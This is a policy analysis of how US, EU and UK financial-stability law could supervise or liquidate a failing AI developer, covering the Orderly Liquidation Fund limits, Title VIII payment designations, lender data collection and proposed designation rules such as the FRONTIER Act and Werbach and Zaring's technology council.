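The Orderly Liquidation Fund is a Treasury credit line, not money collected in advance. The FDIC can use it to lend to the failed company or its bridge company, or to guarantee their debts, but would try private lenders first. Before borrowing from the Treasury, the FDIC needs a liquidation plan that the Treasury Secretary accepts. The interest rate includes a surcharge to encourage early repayment.

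The act limits the borrowing in two stages:

- **In the first 30 days,** the FDIC can borrow up to 10 percent of the company's total consolidated assets, based on its latest available accounts.
- **After that,** it can borrow up to 90 percent of the fair value of the assets available for repayment. It also needs a repayment plan approved by the Treasury. It can move to this limit sooner if it has valued the assets.

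The FDIC repays the loan from the company's income, asset sales or new private borrowing. If these do not cover the loan, creditors in lower-priority classes receive nothing, and the FDIC has to recover the shortfall from other sources.

The FDIC first seeks repayment from creditors who received more than others of the same rank. It may make these extra payments when they help the liquidation, for example to a supplier whose service the bridge company needs to operate. A creditor can keep the extra money if the payment was essential to running the receivership or the bridge company. A cloud company that the FDIC had paid in full to keep the models online would therefore probably not have to return any of it.

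The FDIC must then charge large financial firms for the loss, normally within five years, and taxpayers must not bear any of it. The firms charged are bank holding companies and other financial companies with at least $50 billion in assets, plus any nonbank that FSOC has designated.

Banks would therefore pay for an AI developer's failure. Microsoft, Google and the failed developer's rivals would pay nothing, even if they gained its customers, unless they also counted as financial companies. This makes some sense when a financial firm fails, since other financial firms benefit from a stable market, but it is much harder to defend when the losses come from selling access to models too cheaply. A new law could make AI companies pay instead.

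### A hypothetical developer with $200 billion of assets

An imaginary developer has $200 billion of assets on its books, mostly chips, leases, prepaid computing and goodwill from acquisitions. It loses $10.9 billion a quarter, or about $3.6 billion a month. The quarterly loss is the smaller of the reported figures for OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026.

| Stage | Calculation | Most the FDIC can owe the Fund | Months of losses covered |
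|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 10% of $200 billion | $20 billion | 5.5 |
| Later, if assets available for repayment are worth $60 billion | 90% of $60 billion | $54 billion | 14.9 |
| Later, if they are worth $15 billion | 90% of $15 billion | $13.5 billion | 3.7 |

Each limit applies to total borrowing, including anything borrowed under the earlier limit. If the FDIC borrows the full $20 billion at first and the assets are worth $60 billion, it can borrow another $34 billion. At this rate, the nine months the FDIC expects to need for a large bank would cost about $33 billion, so the later limit of $54 billion would be enough.

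The Fund is repaid before suppliers, so a $33 billion loan to cover those nine months would leave suppliers at most $27 billion of the $60 billion. Keeping the business open for another month helps them only if it adds more than $3.6 billion to the eventual sale price. The FDIC could halve the monthly loss and make the loan last twice as long by training fewer new models, but customers might start leaving for better models elsewhere.

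If the assets are worth only $15 billion, the later limit is $6.5 billion below what the FDIC has already borrowed. The FDIC cannot borrow any more and has to ask the Treasury to approve a repayment plan that the assets cannot fully fund. If it sells everything for $15 billion, at least $5 billion remains unpaid, plus interest and expenses. Large banks could easily afford $5 billion over five years, so the objection to charging them is mainly that it is unfair. They would find it harder to pay for a much larger shortfall during a financial crisis.

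The FDIC could avoid this problem by borrowing only what it needs. If it drew $3.6 billion for the first month, it could still borrow $9.9 billion under the later limit, enough for nearly three more months. But suppliers might demand payment in advance, and the FDIC might have to decide how much to borrow before it knew what the assets were worth.

Assets could plausibly fall from $200 billion to $15 billion because the two limits are based on different measures of assets. A lease appears as an asset in a company's accounts, but the FDIC may not be able to sell it. Goodwill can become worthless, and used chips may fetch little. The models, by contrast, barely appear in the accounts but might be worth a great deal to a buyer. Their value would probably determine which row of the table applied, and it would be very hard to estimate in 30 days.

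A developer that rented its computing power and had spent most of its cash might have far fewer assets. If it had $30 billion of assets, the first limit would be $3 billion, enough to cover about 25 days of losses.

### Liquidating the company without owning it

Section 206 requires the FDIC to determine that its actions are necessary for financial stability and "not for the purpose of preserving" the company. Section 214 requires every company in a Title II receivership to be liquidated and bars the use of taxpayer money to prevent the liquidation.

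The FDIC's plans fit these rules because they separate the company from its business. The old company disappears, its shareholders normally lose everything, and the business continues under new owners. One could object that a firm with the same products, staff and customers has not really been liquidated. The FDIC answers that investors have taken the losses and that the successor will be smaller and able to go through ordinary bankruptcy if it fails again.

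If an AI developer were liquidated under these rules, the FDIC could keep a model running because banks needed it to screen payments, but not solely to protect students who used it for homework. The FDIC could still keep the consumer service open if its subscribers made the business more valuable to a buyer, because the agency must get as much as it practicably can for the assets.

The FDIC also may not take an equity interest in the failed company or its subsidiaries. The Fed's stake in AIG let the public share in any recovery, but the FDIC could not take a similar stake in a developer. It can control a bridge company, which it describes as its own property, but only for a limited time. A government that wanted a permanent stake in a strategically important developer would need another law.

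This is a serious limitation, because a developer operating at a loss needs investors to bear the losses. The Fund makes loans, and the FDIC states that the Fund is not designed "to fill capital shortfalls or absorb losses". The bridge company could sell shares to private investors, and its temporary status would end automatically once they owned 80 percent. If no investor would buy at any price, Title II could delay the models' shutdown but not prevent it.

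### Researchers, computing and security

Title II was written for firms whose value lies largely in loans, securities and customer accounts. It has no special provisions for three things an AI developer's receiver would need to protect.

The most urgent task is keeping the researchers. The largest banks identify key employees in their resolution plans, and the FDIC has prepared ways to retain them. It could offer researchers cash bonuses, but rivals could offer shares that might multiply in value. Under the FDIC's planned exit, creditors receive the shares in the successor company. To compete, the FDIC would have to persuade those creditors within days to set some shares aside for staff.

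Access to computing would be easier to secure in advance. As part of their resolution planning, the largest banks have rewritten important service contracts so that suppliers cannot cancel because of a receivership. Some of these contracts also let a buyer take them over. The FDIC and the Fed have also recommended that the banks' service subsidiaries hold enough money to run for six months without help from the parent. No regulator requires OpenAI to hold a similar reserve. At its third-quarter rate of spending, six months of operating costs would be about $42 billion, almost a third of the money reportedly on its balance sheet.

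Keeping the models secure could be the hardest problem. When the FDIC sells a bank, bidders inspect its records in a secure online data room. A bidder for an AI developer could test the models through ordinary customer access, but it might also ask to examine the weights, and anyone who copied them would have the developer's most valuable asset. The FDIC, as receiver, would need to restrict access while staff were leaving and contractors were arriving. Under the act, the FDIC must consult a failed company's main financial regulator, but an AI developer has none, so the FDIC would have to hire outside experts.

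The receiver's duty to get the most for the assets could increase the risk of theft. Unlike an office building, the same model weights could be sold to several buyers. If five companies each offered $4 billion for a copy and one offered $12 billion for exclusive ownership, selling five copies would raise $8 billion more, but it would also give thieves five places to attack instead of one.

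## Using other financial-stability powers over technology suppliers

An official who cannot designate or liquidate an AI developer still has some powers under current law, but most work through the developer's lenders and customers. Regulators can examine the work a developer does for a bank, collect data from firms that have lent to AI companies, and tighten the rules on that lending. The European Union and Britain have gone further by giving financial authorities direct powers over technology companies that banks depend on. None of these powers would let an official take over a developer that was running out of money.

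### Payment systems under Title VIII

Title VIII of Dodd-Frank lets FSOC designate two things, by the same two-thirds vote, including the Treasury Secretary's, that it needs under section 113.

The first is a financial market utility, which the U.S. Congress defined as anyone who runs a "multilateral system" for transferring, clearing or settling payments, securities or other financial transactions. (Clearing works out who owes what, and settling completes the payment.) The transactions must be among financial institutions, or between them and the system's operator. FSOC designated eight utilities in July 2012, including the operator of CHIPS, a network for large payments between banks. All eight were still designated in February 2024, according to the law firm Cravath's *Potential FSOC Scrutiny of “Big Tech” Firms* (2024).

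The second is a payment, clearing or settlement activity that a financial institution carries out to help complete financial transactions. Sending payment instructions and moving funds count, but negotiation, order entry and other steps before a trade do not. As of February 2024, FSOC had never designated an activity or published guidance on how it would do so.

Title VIII defines a financial institution to include banks, brokers, insurers and "any company engaged in activities that are financial in nature". The definition has no 85 percent test, so an AI developer that earned 1 percent of its revenue from payments could count, although after *Loper Bright* a court would decide for itself whether Congress meant the definition to reach that far.

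FSOC must also find that the utility or activity is, or is likely to become, systemically important, meaning that its failure or disruption could spread serious credit or cash problems among financial firms and threaten the stability of the financial system. Before the final vote, the company can ask for a hearing to show that "substantial evidence" does not support the designation.

After a utility is designated, the Federal Reserve or a market regulator sets standards for managing risk. The utility must give 60 days' notice of major changes to its operations. Its regulator examines it every year and can give it the same kinds of orders it could give a bank.

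A designated utility may also be able to borrow from the Fed in "unusual or exigent circumstances", if it shows that it cannot get enough credit from banks and a majority of the Fed's governors approve the loan. If FSOC designated an AI developer as a utility, the developer could therefore get the kind of public support that the White House ruled out in November 2025. Companies that carry out a designated activity do not get this access to Fed loans.

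### Attempts to use Title VIII on technology companies

In August 2019, Representatives Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez asked the Treasury Secretary to consider having FSOC designate the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google as financial market utilities. A month earlier, the bank Capital One had disclosed that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million Americans from its storage on Amazon's cloud. FSOC designated none of the three.

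The representatives' worry was reasonable, since one cloud failure could disrupt many banks at once, but the definition fits cloud companies poorly. If a group of banks runs a payment network on Amazon's servers, Amazon rents them the machines but doesn't operate the network.

In 2021, a group of senior financial officials suggested using the activity power on stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. They preferred new legislation and wanted FSOC to consider acting if Congress did not. Congress passed a stablecoin law in 2025, and FSOC designated nothing in the meantime.

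Rohit Chopra, then director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and a voting member of FSOC, came closest to raising AI. In a statement on December 18, 2023, which Cravath quotes, he said that large technology firms were "creeping into the financial system" through payment networks, cloud services and the foundation models behind new uses of AI. "It is not enough to draft reports, we must also act," he added. He also said FSOC was "actively evaluating" using its Title VIII powers for the first time, on certain payment activities.

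Cravath suggested that Chopra might have meant cloud providers, stablecoins or payment companies. Chopra did not say which activities FSOC was considering, and his remark about AI models came in a separate passage, so his statement is weak evidence that FSOC ever considered an AI developer. Chopra left office in February 2025 without a designation.

A few weeks after Chopra's statement, Jeffrey Dinwoodie, a Cravath partner and former Treasury official, testified to a House subcommittee about FSOC's designation powers. In *Written Statement of Jeffrey T. Dinwoodie* (2024), he doubted that the Fed had the expertise to supervise financial technology companies under Title I and warned that investors might treat a designation as an implicit government guarantee. The expertise concern is less persuasive for Title VIII because the Fed runs payment systems itself, but a utility's possible access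 to Fed loans strengthens the concern about guarantees.

### When a developer's payments would count

Whether Title VIII could apply to a developer depends on what its software does with the money:

- **A chatbot that passes a shopper's card details to an existing payment company.** The developer might be carrying out a payment activity, because it transmits instructions. But if its service stopped, shoppers could type in their card details themselves.
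- **An AI agent that pays bills from balances the developer holds for its users.** This is much more clearly a payment activity. A failure could leave people without their money, but FSOC would need to show that the trouble could spread to banks or markets.
- **A network on which many banks settle payments that their customers' agents have agreed.** The developer would be operating a multilateral system, so it could qualify as a utility.

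Scale would be an obstacle in the first two cases. Suppose a developer's agents made $1 trillion of purchases a year, or about $2.7 billion a day. That is less than 0.2 percent of the more than $1.5 trillion that CHIPS settles daily. FSOC can consider other factors, such as how many payment systems rely on the developer, but it would struggle to argue that delays in consumer purchases could cause a bank to fail.

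An activity designation would apply only to how the developer handled payments. The Fed could require backup systems or rules for returning customers' money, but it could not use the designation to limit computing contracts or supervise the rest of the business. Unlike a designation under section 113, an activity designation would not make the developer eligible for Title II.

Title VIII could also reach a developer that handles no payments. Under section 807, when another company performs a service "integral to the operation" of a designated utility, the utility's regulator may examine that service as if the utility performed it. If a designated clearing house used a developer's model to calculate how much collateral its members had to post, the regulator could check how the developer supplied and tested the model.

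### Examining the suppliers of banks

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives bank regulators a similar power over a much larger group of suppliers. When a bank pays someone else to do certain kinds of work, federal regulators can regulate and examine that work as if the bank had done it on its own premises. The bank must tell its regulator about the arrangement within 30 days of signing the contract or of the work starting, whichever comes first.

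This is probably the most direct power that US financial regulators now have over an AI developer, because it applies regardless of the developer's line of business and requires no FSOC vote. Regulators already use it on technology companies. In April 2019, for example, Fed examiners inspected an Amazon cloud facility in Virginia.

The list of covered work, which Congress wrote when banks relied on paper checks, includes sorting checks, calculating interest and "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". A model that screens payments for fraud performs a statistical function, and one that summarizes loan files is arguably doing clerical work. A coding assistant is harder to classify, although regulators could argue that the bank uses it to build systems that perform listed functions.

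Many banks use a developer's models through a cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon. The bank's contract is then with the cloud company and the developer is a subcontractor, so regulators would have a weaker claim to examine the developer. The act also does not cover work done for insurers and investment funds, which hold much of the riskier data-center debt.

Examiners could ask a developer how it would keep serving banks if a data center failed, or how much notice it would give before withdrawing a model. They could not make it hold more cash or sign fewer computing contracts. If they disliked its answers, their strongest option would be to tell banks to find a second supplier or stop using the model for essential work.

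### Recommending stricter rules for lenders

Under section 120, FSOC can recommend that financial regulators adopt new or stricter standards for a risky activity. It must consult the regulators, invite public comment and consider the cost to long-term economic growth. Each regulator then has 90 days to adopt the standards, adopt similar ones that FSOC accepts, or explain in writing why it will not, and FSOC cannot overrule a refusal.

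Section 120 covers only financial activities that bank holding companies or nonbank financial companies carry out, so FSOC could not use it to recommend rules for selling access to models. It could recommend rules for lending to AI companies. These would address heavy borrowing by the companies that build data centers, which is the danger with the best evidence.

Suppose a bank lends $6 billion against chips that cost $8 billion. The borrower fails and the bank sells the chips for $5 billion, so it loses $1 billion. If regulators had limited such loans to 60 percent of the chips' cost, the bank could have lent only $4.8 billion and would have lost nothing. The borrower would have needed another $1.2 billion from shareholders, which would also have slowed its expansion.

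However, private credit funds might make the loans that banks turned down because of the limit, and no single regulator sets lending rules for all of these funds. FSOC would have to address recommendations to several regulators, including state insurance regulators, and any of them could refuse.

### Collecting data from lenders

A good recommendation depends on knowing who has lent what to whom. The Office of Financial Research can require reports from any financial company to find out whether that company, or a market it takes part in, threatens financial stability. The Office's director can order these reports after consulting FSOC, without a vote. If a company refuses, the director can issue a subpoena, which a court can enforce. The director must first find in writing that the Office needs the data and coordinate with the company's regulator.

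"Financial company" here has the same meaning as in Title II, but also includes banks and insurers. The Office can therefore ask banks what OpenAI and its suppliers owe them, but it cannot demand financial accounts from OpenAI or from a lending fund incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

In January 2026, Warren and three other senators asked the Treasury to use this power on AI-related debt. The Treasury did not confirm that it would, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). But by July it had drafted a report warning of extensive economic risks if the AI market repeated the dot-com bubble, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026).

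Warren and Blumenthal's bill would turn the request into an order. Under the U.S. Senate's *AI Bubble Transparency Act*:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Office must order financial companies to report their loans to and investments in chip makers, data centers, cloud companies, AI developers and data infrastructure companies.
2. For each loan, the lender reports the size, interest rate, length and collateral. It also reports the borrower's revenue and total debts, including those off its balance sheet.
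3. The Office may exempt small firms, such as banks with less than $10 billion in assets or any firm with less than $500 million at stake.
4. If a company does not comply, the Office must use its subpoena power.
5. Within a year of enactment, FSOC's chair publishes a report on how a collapse in the value of these loans and investments could threaten the financial system. FSOC must then make recommendations under section 120.
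6. By the same deadline, the Office gives the leaders of two congressional committees the data without redactions.

The bill adds little legal power, because the Office can already collect nearly all of this data. It would mainly take away the Treasury's choice about whether to look. Lenders could reasonably object to the last step, since the data would include the terms of private loans and a leak could start the panic the sponsors fear. The schedule is also tight. If the Office took its full 180 days to issue the order, about six months would remain to submit the data, analyze it and write the report.

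Warren and Blumenthal's bill focuses on financial ties. It would show which banks had lent to OpenAI's suppliers, but not which banks relied on OpenAI's models to approve payments. The Office would have to add questions about that reliance itself.

The U.S. Senate referred the bill, S. 4743, to its Banking Committee on June 10, 2026, and the committee had not approved it by early December. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January.

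A newer bill, the AUDIT AI Act, approaches the problem from the borrowers' side. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced it in November. It would have the Securities and Exchange Commission write rules requiring nonfinancial public companies to identify the separate entities, leases and guarantees that finance their AI infrastructure, according to IANS's *US senators seek greater disclosure of AI financing risks* (2026). The rules would cover Oracle and, since its listing, Anthropic. They would not cover OpenAI as long as it remained private, although its listed partners would have to describe their side of the deals.

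### How Europe and Britain choose suppliers

European and British authorities decide whether to oversee a technology company based on how much damage a disruption to its services would do to financial firms. The company does not have to be financial itself, so a developer with no financial revenue could qualify if enough banks relied on it.

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in application since January 2025 | Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 |
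| Who designates | Three EU supervisors, for banking, insurance and securities markets | The Treasury |
| Main test | How many financial firms use the supplier, how important they are, what they use it for, and how easily they could replace it | Whether disruption could threaten financial stability or confidence in the financial system |
| Designated so far | 19 companies in November 2025 | Four in July 2026 and five in November 2026 |
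| Stand-alone AI developers | None | None |

The EU's first list, published on November 18, 2025, includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, along with Oracle, IBM, SAP, Bloomberg and the telephone companies Orange and Deutsche Telekom. Companies not on the list can ask to join it. A supplier from outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within a year of being designated, or European financial firms may no longer use it.

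The list may soon include AI developers. Seyfferth (2026) reported on December 2, in *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen*, that European supervisors expect AI companies to come under direct supervision through DORA.

Britain's regime grew out of a 2021 warning about cloud computing, when a Bank of England committee concluded that finance's growing reliance on a few suppliers could threaten stability unless regulators oversaw them directly (HM Treasury, 2024). The first four designations took effect on July 13, 2026, and covered units of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle (UK government, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*). In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg and the payments and software companies Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. It expects the total to stay small (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates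 BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*).

A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies, according to Financial Institutions News' *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). A survey by the British regulators strengthens that case. It found AI from outside suppliers in 53 percent of financial firms' "high-materiality" systems (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026). Many suppliers could share that 53 percent, so the figure does not show that any one developer is critical.

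Some use of AI developers' models may already fall under both regimes. If a British bank uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, and regulators count that as one of Microsoft's critical services, they can ask Microsoft what would happen if OpenAI failed, but they would have no direct power over OpenAI.

### What the overseers can order

The EU's overseers can demand documents, inspect a supplier's premises and recommend changes to its security or its use of subcontractors. If a supplier blocks their investigation, they can fine it up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide revenue for each day of delay, for up to six months. For a developer with $50 billion of annual revenue, the maximum fine would be about $1.4 million a day, or about $250 million over six months.

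A supplier can refuse a recommendation, but it must explain why, and the overseers can make the refusal public. As a last resort, national authorities can require banks to suspend or end their use of the service. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control these powers give the EU over American cloud companies. An Irish subsidiary may sign the contracts with European banks while its American parent controls the engineers and the software.

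British regulators can make binding rules for a designated supplier, direct it to act and restrict the services it sells to financial firms. These powers cover only the supplier's critical services to the financial sector. The rules require the supplier to test how it would cope with severe disruption, report serious incidents and prepare for an orderly end to its services, including helping customers move their data. The last requirement resembles part of a resolution plan and would be useful if an AI developer failed. But neither regime sets capital requirements or limits how much a supplier can promise to spend.

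Suppose both regimes covered an American developer that had six weeks of cash left. The overseers could demand its forecasts, check its plan for ending services and warn banks to prepare a replacement, but they could not lend it money, stop its creditors from collecting, remove its managers or move its models to a bridge company. If European authorities told banks to stop using the developer, this would protect the banks, but the developer would lose some of its revenue and could fail sooner. It would probably still file for Chapter 11, and the overseers would have to ask an American judge to keep the service running.

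## Writing a designation rule for AI developers

Congress could let officials supervise a large AI developer before it fails, whether or not it is a financial company. The drafters would have to decide which harm counts, which companies the law covers, what those companies must do and who applies the law. The best design would probably combine a fixed spending threshold with case-by-case decisions. Developers above the threshold would automatically have to do inexpensive things, such as writing a resolution plan. Officials would decide which developers must do expensive things, such as holding a large cash reserve.

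### Which harm counts

Dodd-Frank covers only harm to financial stability. The main AI bill in the House covers a different kind of harm, which also would not include a developer's bankruptcy. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed the bill on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

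The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. If OpenAI went bankrupt and banks lost the models that screen their payments, this would not count as a catastrophe under the bill.

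A law about financial failure should cover both the sudden loss of a service that important users cannot replace in time and losses to lenders large enough to make them cut off credit to other borrowers. Congress could count harm to hospitals and public agencies as well as banks, whereas FSOC can consider harm to hospitals and agencies only if it spreads to the financial system. Congress should name those users, because a general phrase such as "harm to the economy" would give a developer's lawyers more to argue about.

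### Werbach and Zaring's technology council

The fullest proposal for a technology version of FSOC comes from two professors at the Wharton School, Werbach and Zaring (2023), in *Systemically Important Technology*. They want Congress to create a legal category called "systemically important network institutions", or SINIs, for technology companies whose failure would spread damage widely. Regulators would consider three factors:

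- **Size,** measured by gross revenue.
- **Interconnectedness,** which they could measure by the number of users or the dollar value of the businesses that depend on the company.
- **Substitutability,** meaning how quickly and easily customers could switch to another supplier.

The process would resemble FSOC's. Regulators would use a simple numerical screen, ask the companies that crossed it for information, and then let them argue that they were not dangerous. Regulators would have to revisit each designation as the market changed.

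The professors' list of candidates includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and less famous companies such as Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, and Workday, which sells personnel software. Facebook is not on the list because losing updates from friends is less serious than losing access to money. Regulators might decide that Google as a whole does not qualify if people could easily switch to other services.

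Werbach and Zaring support their case with a study from RAND, a policy research organization. The study estimated how much the economy would lose if one company's revenue fell by 1 percent. Amazon ranked first, at $77 billion, ahead of every bank. Relative to revenue, the largest loss came from GoDaddy, which registers website names. The researchers mainly wanted to demonstrate a method, so the rankings are more useful than the dollar figures.

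That method would capture only part of an AI developer's importance. It relies on a rule requiring companies to disclose any customer that provides more than 10 percent of their revenue. Those disclosures could show that a cloud company depends on OpenAI's payments, but not that a bank depends on OpenAI's models.

A Technology Stability Oversight Council, or TechSOC, would choose which companies to designate. Its members would be the heads of the Federal Reserve and the agencies for telecommunications, consumer protection, cybersecurity and internet policy. The National Institute of Standards and Technology might join as a liaison. The professors do not want a political appointee close to the President to run the council.

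The proposal keeps Dodd-Frank's general approach but changes much of the detail:

| | Dodd-Frank | Werbach and Zaring |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Financial companies | Technology companies, including fairly small ones |
| Main factors in FSOC's 2012 guidance | Size, interconnectedness, substitutes, borrowing, ready cash, existing regulation | The first three only |
| Council | Financial regulators, led by the Treasury Secretary | Mostly technology regulators |
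| Supervisor after designation | Federal Reserve | Undecided, perhaps a task force of agencies |
| Tests | Financial stress tests | Emergency drills once or twice a year |
| Living will | Yes | Yes |
| Protection against losses | Minimum capital | Possibly a "rainy day" fund |
| Power to take over a failed company | Title II | None |

### Adapting the plan to developers that lose money

Werbach and Zaring wrote mostly about hacks and outages at profitable companies. Their closest example to an AI developer is ride-hailing a few years ago, when Uber and Lyft were losing money. If investors had stopped funding them, cities that had come to rely on them could have lost a major form of transport. Werbach and Zaring admit that this scenario might be fanciful, but OpenAI also spends more than it earns and depends on new funding.

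Two of the factors they leave out, borrowing and ready cash, would identify this danger. A regulator who looked only at size, interconnectedness and substitutability would give the same rating to a developer with three years of cash and one with three weeks. An AI law should therefore add to its factors the months of cash remaining, non-cancellable computing payments and reliance on new funding.

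The emergency drills would be easy to adapt. In one drill, OpenAI might have to assume that investors stop funding it and its revenue falls from $50 billion to $25 billion a year while its costs stay the same. Its expected cash burn would rise from $45 billion to $70 billion a year. If the $130 billion reportedly on its balance sheet is all cash, it would last about 22 months instead of 35. In another drill, a developer might have to show how it would keep serving hospitals and banks if its largest cloud supplier cut it off.

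A rainy-day fund would need stricter rules than the professors describe. They imagine a company using it to hire programmers after a hack. An AI developer's fund should pay to keep essential services running during a sale or shutdown. Three months of OpenAI's operating costs would be about $21 billion, or 16 percent of the money on its balance sheet. Managers of a struggling company would be tempted to spend the fund on another training run, so the law should require a regulator's consent before they withdraw any of it.

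The professors also argue that designation proved itself in 2020, when banks withstood the pandemic and helped to distribute government aid. But the banks' performance is better evidence for years of supervision that begins at a fixed threshold than for a council that picks companies one by one. Dodd-Frank covers large bank holding companies automatically, based on their assets, so FSOC did not choose them. In 2020 FSOC still had eight payment and clearing utilities under designation, but no longer any nonbank financial companies. The Fed was also supporting markets with emergency lending programs, which further weakens the professors' argument.

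### Regulating the company instead of the model

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that AI laws should apply to companies that spend heavily on advanced AI, rather than to particular models or uses.

Tests based on a model's properties become outdated quickly. A common test is whether a developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train the model. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that probably fell below that threshold but beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Lawmakers would also have to decide whether to count failed training runs and the computing used to produce training data. Companies and their spending change more slowly and are easier for lawmakers to follow.

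Some dangers also come from how a company operates. A developer might guard its secrets poorly or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a procedural failure can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does later.

Their main concern is dangerous technology, but the argument is even stronger for financial failure, because the company that signed the contracts owes the payments, and creditors have claims on it rather than on its models.

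As an example, they suggest covering any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act instead combine computing with revenue. The New York figure appears in The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act uses computing, revenue and spending:

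| Rule | Calculations used to train a model | Financial threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's example | No test | More than $1 billion of AI research and development in a year |
| California and New York | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million of annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years |
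| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developer | More than 10²⁶ | More than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years |

The FRONTIER Act puts more duties on larger developers. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit. Very large ones must hire a licensed outside organization to assess them continuously. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties on these subjects, including duties like those in California, New York and Illinois.

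Congress had not passed the FRONTIER Act by early December, and the bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that in late August one House member was still pushing for a committee to take it up in September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of the AI bills approved by committees had reached the House floor.

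Its three-year window would still be a good model for a law about financial failure. Suppose a developer spends $12 billion on AI development in one year, then runs short of money and spends $1 billion in each of the next two. Its three-year total of $14 billion keeps it above the spending threshold for very large developers. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, it would escape supervision in the third year if it planned to spend no more than $1 billion, even though a regulator would most need to watch it then.

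The bill's approach to changing the thresholds would work less well, because a Commerce Department official could raise them but not lower them. If cheaper training let a company build an essential service for $500 million, only Congress could bring that company into the "large" category. A law about financial failure should let officials add a company below the threshold if they can show that important users depend on it.

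### How companies might restructure to escape

A developer could try to split its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example when they decide who controls a bank. There are also so few leading developers that a sudden reorganization would be obvious.

The FRONTIER Act adds the revenue and spending of a developer's "affiliates" to its own, but its definition of affiliates covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary". Laws of this kind usually say "directly or indirectly". Without the word "directly", a lawyer could argue that a subsidiary the developer owns directly does not count. Congress almost certainly did not intend that result, and it could fix the definition by changing a few words.

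A developer could not avoid the spending threshold by leasing chips from a separate company, because its lease payments for training would count as spending. But the leasing company's debts would not appear in the developer's accounts, so each developer should have to report every company that has borrowed mainly to serve it, even if the developer owns no part of that company.

Some restructuring reduces risk, as GE Capital's sales did. The law should let a developer leave supervision only after officials verify that it has cut its computing commitments rather than moved them to a partner.

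### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google under both kinds of rule

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all be very large developers under the FRONTIER Act. Google qualifies easily because the bill counts revenue from the whole group. OpenAI's operating costs were about $21 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it would reach $10 billion of development spending even if only half of those costs were for development. Anthropic's revenue and adjusted profit margins imply about $30 billion of costs in the first nine months of the year. It would reach $10 billion if about a third of that was for development, without counting earlier spending.

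A list of factors separates the three companies:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act category | Very large | Very large | Very large |
| Size | About $50 billion of annualized revenue | About $67 billion | Much larger, mostly from advertising |
| Interconnectedness | About $1.4 trillion of computing commitments | About $441 billion of non-cancellable commitments | Supplies cloud services and chips to other companies |
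| Substitutability | Most users could switch quickly, but some banks would need months | Similar | Similar for its models, harder for its cloud services |
| Ability to survive a bad year | Less than three years of cash at the present rate | Adjusted operating profit and perhaps $203 billion of cash and securities | Profits from other businesses |
| Case for designating its AI business because of financial risk | Strongest | Moderate | Weak |

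The threshold puts all three under the same rules, although OpenAI is much more likely than Google to need new money. That would be acceptable if the rules required only a report and a living will, but wasteful if they required Google to set aside billions of dollars for a risk its other income already covers.

Werbach and Zaring's three factors would give a different ranking, probably with Google's cloud business first. Werbach and Zaring don't settle whether regulators should judge a conglomerate as a whole or by its parts. For financial failure, the answer should depend on who bears the losses. Officials could judge the group if Google's parent legally guaranteed its AI unit's contracts, but should judge the unit if the parent had no obligation to honor them.

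CoreWeave would fall outside the FRONTIER Act unless it trained a frontier model, because renting out computers does not make a company a frontier developer. Under a rule based on a list of factors, it might qualify for designation before Anthropic, since it has borrowed heavily and depends on a few customers. A law limited to developers would therefore miss the kind of company most likely to hurt its lenders. Congress could require such companies to report their debts without applying all the developer rules to them.

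### Who should decide

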